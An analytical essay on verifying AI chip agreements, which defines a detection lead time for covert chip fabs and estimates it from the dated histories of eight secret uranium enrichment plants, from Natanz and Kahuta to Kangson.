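# Would a secret chip factory be found before it mattered? Detection times for covert fabs and uranium enrichment plants

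## What has to be measured: the date of discovery and the date of useful output

Several proposed international agreements would limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the chips that train and run it. Suppose a state joins such an agreement and then starts building a chip factory that it has not declared. Two periods have to be measured from the start of construction: how long the other parties take to learn what the building is for, and how long the factory takes to produce enough AI chips to matter. The other parties have some time to act before the state has those chips only if discovery comes first.

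States have also built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and arms controllers have long judged verification by whether discovery comes before useful output. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thought that almost forty years of experience supported no other workable standard. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, counting a warning as early if it arrives before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Daley (2026) wrote in *Proving the Negative* that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if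 it catches a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### What the two kinds of plant make

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. An enrichment plant raises that share. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which moves the slightly heavier uranium-238 outward and leaves the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in cascades. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as high enriched uranium and treats it as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. The same kind of centrifuge can produce uranium at either level, so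 agreements have to limit what a plant produces and cannot simply ban the machine.

*Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (US National Academies, 2005) gives the example of a plant that turns 1,000 kg of natural uranium into 4 kg enriched to 90% and 996 kg of depleted waste. About half of the 7.1 kg of uranium-235 in the natural uranium ends up in the product. At that rate, it takes roughly seven tonnes of natural uranium to produce 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's figure for one bomb's worth. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) cites an estimate by Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant making about a bomb's worth a year would be small, covering some 500 square metres and drawing less than 100 kilowatts.

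A fab, short for fabrication plant, makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 30 cm across. Its machines deposit a film on the wafer, print a pattern on the film with light, and etch away the unwanted parts. They repeat this cycle over months, in hundreds of steps. The printing step, lithography, needs the scarcest equipment. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV). Chipmakers label each generation of their technology as a process node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm, though these names no longer match any measurement on the chip. They measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, and its yield as the share of chips on a wafer that work. To finish an AI processor, a packaging plant mounts the working chip beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap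 and Barten, 2026), only three firms make HBM and only ASML makes EUV machines.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, because computing power largely determines what an AI system can do and because chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects from a centralised supply chain. The comparison fits the manufacture of chips better than their use, because highly enriched uranium has few civilian purposes, whereas the chips that could train a forbidden model could also run a permitted one.

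Fabs matter because a count of AI chips would start there. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from production onward, since a hidden data centre may be too hard to spot. A data centre with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws only about 6 megawatts, and performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have parties make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of a single H100. Chips from an undeclared fab would never enter the count, because these measures only work for chips that leave a known factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think the danger is remote for now, because a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large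 and complex to build covertly, and they expect that to hold for some years. They may well be right, but they don't estimate how long such a fab would stay hidden or how soon it would produce chips, and a verifier needs both numbers.

### Lead time

The detection lead time, L, is the date of meaningful output minus the date of detection:

L = T(output) − T(detection)

Meaningful output is enough product to change the strategic position, either one bomb's worth of enriched uranium or a stated quantity of AI compute. Detection occurs when a verifier learns of the facility and its likely purpose.

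In a hypothetical case, a state breaks ground on a covert fab in January 2030 and has made a meaningful quantity of AI chips by July 2033. If the other parties discover the fab in January 2032, L is 18 months. If they discover it in July 2033, L is zero. If they discover it in January 2034, L is minus six months, and the chips are already in use. A positive L does not guarantee success, because the other parties must also be able to do something useful in that time.

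L = B − D, where B is the time from ground-breaking to meaningful output and D is the time from ground-breaking to detection. In the first version of the story, L is 42 months minus 24, or 18 months. Separating B from D is useful because different evidence bears on each. Fabs that companies have built openly show how long B is likely to be, while the nearest large body of experience for D is the history of secret enrichment plants. Both durations must start from the same milestone. If an analyst counts B from ground-breaking but D from the state's decision to build in January 2029, a year earlier, L comes out at six months instead of 18.

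### Which dates to use

Five milestones cover the life of almost any production plant up to the point where it matters.

| Milestone | Enrichment plant | Fab | Invented fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Government approves the project | Government approves the project | January 2029 |
| Ground-breaking | Excavation or tunnelling begins | Excavation begins | January 2030 |
| Equipment installation | First centrifuges go in | First lithography and etching machines go in | July 2031 |
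| First product | First enriched uranium leaves a cascade | First working chips | July 2032 |
| Meaningful output | One bomb's worth | A stated quantity of AI compute | July 2033 |

In nuclear law, the date that counts can be the date of the decision to build, even though that decision leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Under the current IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state should send preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and a plant still under construction can already count as undeclared. A violation may therefore begin a year or more before construction starts. Under an AI agreement without a similar clause, an empty factory shell would be legal, so an intelligence service that found one early would not have detected a breach.

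If a state puts its machines into an existing building, there is no ground-breaking to measure from, so the starting point has to be equipment installation.

The interval between first product and meaningful output also differs between the two industries. A centrifuge plant typically reaches its full rate within hours of starting, according to Miller's analysis, which Cochran reproduces, so the time it takes to enrich enough uranium for a bomb depends mostly on how many centrifuges are running. A fab's first wafers take months to come through, and many of the early chips fail. Treating a newly operating fab like a newly operating enrichment plant therefore sets the date of useful output too early.

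Detection needs the same care, because knowledge of a hidden plant builds up over time. Three levels are worth dating separately:

- **Suspicion.** Someone has noticed odd purchases or a guarded excavation, or has heard a defector's story, but cannot say what the site is.
- **Intelligence confidence.** At least one service judges that it knows the site and its purpose. It may tell nobody, to protect the source.
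- **Public or inspectorate confirmation.** Inspectors get in, the state admits the plant, or a government publishes evidence that others accept.

"Detection" without a qualifier refers to intelligence confidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the nuclear system usually gets from there to confirmation: national intelligence agencies volunteer tips to the international inspectors, who combine them with their own more limited information, identify a suspect site and then investigate. Each handover takes time, and an agency may delay sharing a tip for years to protect its source.

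The invented fab is suspected in January 2031, intelligence agencies become confident it exists in January 2032, and it is confirmed in January 2034. L depends heavily on which pair of dates goes into the formula.

| Detection date | L, counting to first product | L, counting to meaningful output |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | +18 months | +30 months |
| Intelligence confidence | +6 months | +18 months |
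| Confirmation | −18 months | −6 months |

For the same factory and the same events, the table's results range from detection two and a half years before useful output to detection a year and a half after it. The choice of dates can therefore make a verification system look like a success or a failure. Dates of first suspicion are the least trustworthy. Once a plant has been discovered, someone can nearly always find an early report that pointed to it, while the reports that led nowhere are overlooked. Dating detection from first suspicion gives the verifier credit for a report that it could not, at the time, distinguish from its false alarms.

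### The IAEA's two yardsticks

For uranium and plutonium, verifiers at least agree on what to count. The IAEA's significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. It is currently 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium that is less than 20% uranium-235, which would still need enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

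The second yardstick deals with speed. The earlier IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) set timeliness detection goals by type of material:

- one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, such as high enriched uranium or separated plutonium;
- three months for directly usable material still inside irradiated fuel;
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or transmutation (a change of element in a reactor), such as natural or low enriched uranium.

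These goals are loosely based on conversion times, the IAEA's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components. The shortest estimate is 7 to 10 days, for high enriched uranium metal, and the longest is 3 to 12 months, for low enriched uranium. Both assume that the state has already built its workshops and tested the rest of the bomb.

The IAEA's 2022 edition no longer lists the three figures among its safeguards concepts, although it still ties the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals. It also redefines detection time. In 2001 the term meant the longest time that may pass between a diversion of material and its discovery, similar to D above. It now means an estimate of the time available for discovery before the state reaches the end of its path to a weapon, similar to B.

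An IAEA advisory group proposed both yardsticks in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Cochran objects to both. He finds the 7 to 10 days for metal realistic, since by his reckoning Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That makes a one-month goal hard to explain, because the work it is meant to pre-empt could be finished within the month. He adds that even a month leaves too little time for diplomacy. He also repeats an earlier proposal to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and high enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If a hidden plant makes one significant quantity a year at a steady rate, that cut would move the date of meaningful output from twelve months after start-up to about six weeks, shortening L by more than ten months.

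The timeliness goals set how often inspectors visit known sites, where the worry is that somebody removes material. They don't cover secret enrichment plants. Only the significant quantity applies directly to those plants, as the marker for T(output).

### No agreed counterpart for AI compute

AI compute has no agreed threshold and no agreed equivalent of the conversion time, which would be the time a prepared state needs to turn a stock of new chips into a dangerous model. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four name no threshold, and the outright caps on training in the other four range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations.

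Part of this difficulty comes from the subject being new, but part of it will last. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on fixed physics, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous AI system falls as algorithms improve, so any compute threshold would need regular revision. Unlike bomb material, chips also keep producing after delivery, so a cap on total operations can be converted into a number of chips only once someone has decided how long they may run. Negotiators could still pick a figure, as they have before with less evidence. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

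Until they do, anyone estimating L for a covert fab has to state the quantity of compute assumed. If the invented fab adds the same amount of compute every month from July 2032 and reaches the threshold after a year, detection in January 2032 gives an L of 18 months. Halving the threshold reduces L to 12 months. If the threshold is ten times larger, the fab does not reach it until July 2042, and L rises to ten and a half years.

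## Dating the known enrichment plants, from construction to discovery to output

Eight secret enrichment projects left enough evidence to be dated: Natanz and Fordow in Iran, Kahuta in Pakistan, Libya's centrifuge programme, Pilcaniyeu in Argentina, Iraq's electromagnetic plants, and Yongbyon and Kangson in North Korea. Foreign intelligence services identified the Iranian, Pakistani and Libyan projects before they had made enough material for a bomb. They missed Pilcaniyeu, the Iraqi plants and the enrichment hall at Yongbyon. It is still unclear when they understood what Kangson was.

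Few of the dates are firm. Discovery, war or technical problems kept several of these plants from making enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so any output date for them is a projection. Construction dates often come from the state that built the plant, which may have legal reasons to misstate them slightly. Detection dates come largely from intelligence officials, who have an interest in saying they knew early.

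### Natanz

Iran was working on centrifuges long before it had an enrichment plant. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), it began by searching the technical literature in 1985, then bought drawings and sample parts from a clandestine supply network in 1987. A. Q. Khan, the engineer who built Pakistan's enrichment plant, ran that network. Between 1997 and 2002, Iranian engineers assembled and tested centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. By Iran's account, they first fed one with uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 1999. Inspectors did not learn of the gas tests until 2003. That November, the IAEA told its members that Iran had acknowledged 18 years of centrifuge development (PBS, 2003).

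Construction at Natanz began long after the programme did. The IAEA dates the start of construction to 2001, though some accounts put it in 2000. Iran was building a pilot plant there for about 1,000 centrifuges and an underground commercial plant for more than 50,000.

At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, described two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, which it said Iran was building behind front companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). The exiles are often credited with discovering Natanz, but the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has disputed this for years. His *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) cites a December 2002 report by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs's sources told him that American analysts had been "hardening suspicions" about Natanz for about a year, using reconnaissance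 images and information on purchases. Hibbs also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the precise coordinates about six months before his article. Lewis thinks that somebody then leaked the information to the exiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence was the source.

American officials had an obvious interest in the earlier date. After David Kay, who had led the search for weapons in Iraq, suggested that the revelations about Iran and Libya had surprised the CIA, its director, George Tenet, publicly denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. But Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, also confirmed to the Associated Press that his agency had received information roughly six months before December 2002. He had little reason to help the CIA's reputation,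 and the admission raised the awkward question of what the IAEA had done with the coordinates. A 2003 Washington Institute analysis also says that intelligence agencies knew of some Iranian sites long before the press conference.

The exiles also got the plant's purpose wrong, describing Natanz as a place for producing nuclear fuel, so their press conference doesn't quite count as detection. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, credits Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) with first publicly identifying the site as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002. ISIS, a Washington research group, had bought satellite photographs of the site. In later retellings, including the Monitor's, the exiles announce an enrichment plant from the start.

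Inspectors took another half year to reach Natanz. ElBaradei asked Iran about the site in September 2002, and the two sides agreed on an October visit, which was postponed to 21–22 February 2003. Iran declared both plants for the first time during that visit, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The pilot plant was nearly complete, with more than 100 centrifuge casings in place. Under the rules that then applied to Iran, it had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, so it did not have to declare anything for most of the construction period.

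That gives four dates for the discovery of Natanz:

- suspicion in about December 2001, from imagery and procurement;
- intelligence confidence by mid-2002, since the United States would hardly have sent coordinates to the IAEA without it;
- public knowledge of the location in August 2002 and of the purpose in December;
- confirmation by inspectors in February 2003.

The pilot plant's first product came only about a year after the United States had alerted the IAEA, when Iran put UF6 into a single centrifuge on 25 June 2003. But a few machines produce almost nothing. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) calculated that 3,000 of Iran's centrifuges would need two years to make the uranium for one bomb at the rate they were then achieving. At that rate, the 164-machine cascade that Iran was finishing at the pilot plant in October 2003 would have needed more than 36 years.

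Iran shut the cascade down in November 2003, during talks with European governments. It restarted enrichment tests at the pilot plant in February 2006 and put the main plant into operation in February 2007, according to the IAEA (2010). The date by which Natanz had produced enough material for a bomb depends on which material is counted.

The main plant made only low enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) reports that it had produced 839 kg of enriched UF6 by 17 November 2008 and, by Iran's estimate, 1,763 kg by 30 October 2009. About two-thirds of that weight is uranium. If the uranium averaged 3.5% uranium-235, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, the stock passed 25 kg of uranium-235 in about February 2009. Some of that would be lost as waste in further enrichment, so the true date is a little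 later. This fits Arms Control Association's *Iran's Growing Weapons Capability and Its Impact on Negotiations*, which says that earlier in 2009 the stock had become large enough to offer a quick route to a weapon. The IAEA's threshold for low enriched uranium is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, and at the same pace the plant would have reached it in spring 2011. If only highly enriched uranium counts, the date is about May 2022, a year after Iran began enriching to 60% at the pilot plant.

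Counted from mid-2002, L is therefore about six and a half years, nine years or twenty years. The early 2009 date is the most useful, because a state holding that much low enriched uranium has already done most of the separation work. But six and a half years is too generous to the verifiers, because discovery led to talks that slowed the plant. In February 2003 Iran told inspectors that the main plant would start receiving centrifuges in early 2005, two years before it began operating. If Iran had kept to that schedule and then progressed at its later pace, it would have had the same stock by about early 2007, and L would have been four and a half years.

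### Fordow

Inspectors at Natanz made it hard for Iran to make bomb material there unnoticed. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials reasoned that Iran's obvious option was a second secret plant, and their intelligence services looked for one. They found Fordow, a set of tunnels in a mountain north of Qom, where Iran intended to install about 3,000 centrifuges.

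The date when construction of Fordow began is disputed. Iran told the IAEA that its atomic energy organisation received the site in the second half of 2007 and started building the plant then. The IAEA replied that commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and that several governments dated the design work to 2006. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* places the start of the enrichment plant after January 2006 and before June 2007. ISIS's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* then added a photograph from 10 June 2006 that showed no renewed activity, so if the IAEA is right that work resumed in 2006, it did so in the second half of the year.

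The dispute over when construction began matters legally because Iran announced in March 2007 that it would no longer follow a rule it had accepted in 2003, which required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. American officials said that construction had begun before the announcement. Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) argues that it began well afterwards, partly because the American intelligence estimate of November 2007 cited no evidence of a second enrichment site. That is weak evidence for a late start, since by the US government's account its analysts did not yet know what the tunnels were for. The IAEA held that the rule bound Iran whichever date was right.

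Iran said it had prepared Fordow as one of several protected sites for various organisations and later turned it over to enrichment. Counting from the earlier tunnelling in 2002 would lengthen the times to detection and to output equally, by about four years, so the lead time, L, would not change.

Fordow's detection date needs care because analysts appear to have found the site in stages. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* quotes a Western official who said that analysts first noticed an anti-aircraft missile battery at the foot of the mountain and tried to work out what it was protecting. Satellite images then showed heavy excavation. For some time afterwards, Fordow was one of several suspected sites under watch. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* also cites digging seen from space as one of several sources of intelligence.

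White House officials said in September 2009 that they had known of the Qom facility "for several years". According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, from the same month, the United States had observed the site for several years but had gathered enough evidence only "earlier this year" for high confidence that Iran meant to enrich uranium there. High confidence therefore dates from the first half of 2009, about two and a half years after work resumed.

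Iran formally disclosed Fordow in a vague letter to the IAEA dated 21 September 2009. The United States, Britain and France briefed the agency on 24 September and went public the next day. A dataset that recorded only who spoke first would list the plant as a voluntary declaration. The White House officials said Iran had learned that the secret was out, but in the prepared answers, the reply to why Iran had revealed the site is "We do not know." When Iran sent the letter, the three governments already had their evidence and had been working on the briefing since the summer.

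Inspectors entered on 26 October and found pipes, cables and mounting pads for centrifuges, but no centrifuges. Iran planned to operate the plant in 2011, and American analysts thought it could not enrich uranium before 2010. Enrichment began in December 2011, under inspection.

Estimates differ on how much Fordow would have produced in secret. The White House officials said a bomb or two a year, and the figure in the prepared answers was roughly one. Iran Watch objected that Iran would have to quadruple the output of each centrifuge to reach two bombs a year, and that at the 2009 rate the plant would need two years per bomb. If all 3,000 machines had started at the beginning of 2011, the plant would have produced enough material for a bomb between the middle of that year and the end of 2012. L is then between two and four years. The low end is safer for planning, since a state that builds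 a secret plant would probably install its best machines.

### Libya

Libya's programme consisted mostly of purchases. After a failed attempt with a foreign expert in the 1980s and an unsatisfactory deal with Khan around 1990, Libya went back to Khan's network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008). Libya said it had first successfully tested a single machine by October 2000, and had then begun to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

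Libya's 92 centrifuges were of the same basic design as Iran's, and at Iran's 2009 production rate they would have needed about 65 years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The main danger was Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges of a better type, whose parts began to arrive in quantity in December 2002. No rotating parts ever came, so Libya could not have assembled a complete machine from the delivery.

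Intelligence services were watching Khan's network as well as Libya. Lewis cites the journalist Ron Suskind's account that American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify its customers. The Butler review, a British government inquiry of 2004, says that in 2000 British intelligence assessors thought Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. In October 2003 the American and British governments had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December, after months of secret talks with both governments, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes.

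IAEA inspectors had been visiting Libya for years without learning of the equipment they saw in crates around Tripoli in December 2003, according to the Washington Post's *Libya Nuclear Program Detailed* (2003). Their earlier visits were to Libya's declared research reactor.

Opinions differed on how far Libya had got. Libya called its programme early-stage and said it had enriched no uranium. The IAEA later found its statements "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase the agency reserves for claims it lacks the information to confirm fully. But a Washington Institute analysis quotes press reports that American and British visitors saw centrifuges apparently in working order, and a Western official who called the programme serious. These descriptions can both be true, since Libya had working machines but too few to matter, and a large order that lacked its most difficult component.

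Libya has no output date. Detection took three to six years from the first delivery, depending on whether the British suspicion of 2000 or the seizure of 2003 counts as confident detection. The later date is better documented, because intercepting that cargo required knowing both its contents and its destination.

### Kahuta

Khan built his career on the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. He had worked for a Dutch contractor to URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of its centrifuges. Construction of the plant began in 1976. Pakistan had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the plant broke no treaty obligation, and the IAEA had no right to inspect it.

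Pakistan's foreign purchases exposed the Kahuta plant. Pakistan could not make most of what the plant needed, so its agents bought parts across Western Europe through firms with harmless-sounding names. In 1978 they ordered high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from a British company. A member of parliament asked about the sale that summer, which put some of the evidence on the public record. By early 1979 American intelligence was confident enough in its conclusions that the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April. Press reports about Khan's time in the Netherlands also appeared that spring.

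The date of output is much less certain. Khan later claimed a first small success at enrichment in 1978 and weapon-grade uranium by the early 1980s, but he was prone to self-promotion, and American assessments at the time pointed to the mid-1980s. Most accounts place the first bomb's worth of uranium between 1983 and 1986. Detection came in early 1979, so L is four to seven years, the longest well-supported figure among plants that went on to make highly enriched uranium without inspection.

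This interval was long in good part because the project was new. Pakistan had to turn stolen designs into working machines while building the plant to hold them. Its later customers could buy the experience it had gained.

### Pilcaniyeu and Iraq

In 1978, Argentina began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, a remote settlement in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method in which UF6 is pumped through porous barriers and the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Argentina was also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 1983, a few weeks before the military government handed power to an elected president, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced that the country had mastered enrichment. American intelligence had not identified the plant.

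Pilcaniyeu stayed secret for five years, until Argentina itself announced it. Diffusion plants are large and use a great deal of electricity, so missing one was a worse failure for the verifiers than missing a centrifuge hall would have been. The consequences were slight because the plant worked badly and never made highly enriched uranium in quantity. Any L for it would therefore reflect Argentina's engineering difficulties more than how closely anyone was watching.

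Iraq chose an even older method, electromagnetic separation, which turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends it with a powerful magnet. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped the process as wasteful. Much of the technique had been published, export controls barely covered the equipment, and Western analysts were watching for centrifuge parts rather than giant magnets.

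Iraq began building its main electromagnetic enrichment plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, in about 1987, and a twin at Ash Sharqat soon afterwards. The first separators at Tarmiya were running in 1990. By January 1991, when the Gulf War began, eight of the seventy planned for the first stage were operating, and they had made well under a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya during the war without knowing what it was for.

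Outsiders discovered the programme in May and June 1991, after Iraq's defeat. A defector described it to American officials. Satellite images showed Iraqis moving large metal discs, which specialists recognised as parts of the magnets. In late June inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the programme in July. The country had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists developed the separators elsewhere on the same site.

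In *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Tenet (2004) conceded that the CIA and other services had "significantly underestimated" Iraq's progress and that the country had been only a few years from a weapon. Tarmiya's designers aimed for about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, so even at full capacity the plant would have needed almost two years to make enough for one bomb. A reasonable guess for its output date is the mid-1990s.

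Iraq's lead time (L) is best left blank. Detection in mid-1991 would nominally give a positive value of a few years, but the war had stopped production, and the inspectors who followed had rights that no peacetime inspector possessed. Tarmiya had been under construction or in use for about four years when the war reached it, and nothing suggests that anyone was about to find it without the war and the inspections.

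### Yongbyon and Kangson

North Korea's first known centrifuge hall was at Yongbyon, the country's most closely watched nuclear site. On 12 November 2010 officials there took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, into a building with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. He had expected a "couple of dozen", according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, calls the first view through the window "stunning".

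Hecker's hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before his visit. The start date is plausible, because Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a disused workshop for reactor fuel. North Korea expelled the last inspectors and American technicians in 2009, then gutted the building and put the centrifuges inside, so there was no excavation to show up in satellite images. Analysts had already spotted the large open pit for a new reactor at the same complex in overhead images.

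Analysts had suspected for years that North Korea had an enrichment programme, and North Korea admitted to one in June 2009. That September it told the United Nations that its experimental enrichment had succeeded. But Hecker writes that this facility, in the middle of the fuel fabrication site, had gone undetected. By his account, it was discovered 19 months after construction began, because North Korea chose to show it to a visitor.

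Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. Officials said the cascades produced only reactor fuel, but he estimated that the hall could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged them. A bomb's worth is about 28 kg at 90% enrichment. If the plant had started making only highly enriched uranium at full capacity on the day of his visit, it would have reached that amount in a little over eight months, in July 2011. L is therefore at least eight months, if the hosts' dates are true. If North Korea had waited another year to show him the hall, L could have been negative.

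North Korean engineers fitted out a hall of 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months, so they had presumably practised elsewhere. Hecker noted that cascades of this size normally take much longer to bring into full operation. He worried most that a second plant of equal or greater capacity was already making bomb material at another site.

That place may well have been Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang. Satellite images show the main building going up in about 2002. In 2018, researchers and journalists publicly identified the site as a suspected enrichment plant and reported that American intelligence had been watching it for years. Nobody outside government can say when American intelligence became confident that it was one. Some independent specialists still doubted the identification, and suggested that workers there made centrifuge parts and that the building contained no working cascades. The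 doubts weakened in September 2024, when North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges and analysts matched the hall to a building at Kangson.

If Kangson did enrich uranium from about 2003, as some of the 2018 reports said, it almost certainly made enough for a bomb before the public heard of it. At a tenth of the capacity that Hecker reported for Yongbyon, this would have taken about seven years, until about 2010. L would then be minus eight years if detection is dated to the public naming in 2018. If detection is dated to when intelligence agencies became confident, L is unknown and might be positive. The choice of detection date makes a bigger difference for Kangson than for any other case, and the evidence about what went on inside is also the poorest.

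### What came to light in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 North Korea published photographs of Kim in a second centrifuge hall, which analysts placed at Yongbyon. That June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that it was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features similar to Kangson's. The agency had spotted a probable enrichment plant from imagery alone while North Korea was still building it. Unlike in 2002, it knew what such a building looks like. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that the North was running centrifuges at four sites. The public knows very little about at least one or two of them.

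Satellite images published in October 2020 showed new underground construction near Natanz, in Iran, which the IAEA linked to a centrifuge assembly plant. Five years later, tunnelling was continuing under the mountain and inspectors had not been inside. The site was visible almost as soon as digging began, but outsiders still cannot say with confidence whether Iran intends only to assemble centrifuges there or also to run them.

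On 12 June 2025 Iran announced it had built another enrichment site in a secure place. Israel attacked the next day, before inspectors could visit. Grossi later said the site was at Isfahan, a complex the IAEA had inspected for decades. Iran has not published a construction date, and it is not public whether foreign intelligence services already knew of the site, so the site can't yet be included with the other cases.

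### The dates side by side

The table measures time from the start of construction, or for Libya from the first delivery of centrifuges. Where no source shows when intelligence agencies became confident about a plant, the table uses the date of disclosure. For Natanz, meaningful output means enough low enriched uranium for a bomb after further enrichment, and the lower figure excludes the delay that followed discovery. The output figures for Fordow, Yongbyon and Kangson are projections from capacity. All figures are in years and rounded.

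| Plant | How it came to light | Construction to detection | Construction to meaningful output | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz (2001) | Imagery and procurement, mid-2002 | 1 | 5½ to 7½ | +4½ to +6½ |
| Fordow (late 2006) | Imagery and other intelligence, first half of 2009 | 2½ | 4½ to 6½ | +2 to +4 |
| Kahuta (1976) | Procurement, early 1979 | 3 | 7 to 10 | +4 to +7 |
| Libya (1997) | Informant and procurement, 2000 to 2003 | 3 to 6 | Never reached | No figure |
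| Pilcaniyeu (1978) | State's announcement, November 1983 | 5 | Never reached | No figure |
| Tarmiya, Iraq (about 1987) | Defector, imagery and inspectors after a war, mid-1991 | 4 | Never reached | No figure |
| Yongbyon hall (April 2009) | Shown to a visitor, November 2010 | 1½ | At least 2¼ | At least +¾ |
| Kangson (about 2002) | Public naming, 2018; intelligence date unknown | 16 | 8 or less | −8 or worse |

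## What the enrichment record can and cannot predict

Foreign intelligence services clearly uncovered four of the eight projects themselves: Natanz after about one year, Fordow after two and a half, Kahuta after three, and Libya's programme after three to six. The median is close to three years. That figure leaves out the plants that intelligence services missed, so applying it to the next hidden plant would be risky.

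### From a median to a probability

The simplest way to turn a median into a forecast is to use a hazard rate, h, which is the chance per unit of time that someone discovers a plant that is still hidden. If h is constant, the chance that a plant stays hidden for T years is

P(still hidden after T years) = exp(−hT)

At the median this probability is one half, so h is ln 2, or 0.693, divided by the median. A median of three years gives h ≈ 0.23 a year. The chance of discovery within a year is slightly lower, about 21%, because the hazard applies only to plants that are still hidden.

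| Median time to discovery | h per year | Found within 5 years | Within 7 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.35 | 82% | 91% | 97% |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 years | 0.12 | 44% | 55% | 69% |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 29% | 38% | 50% |

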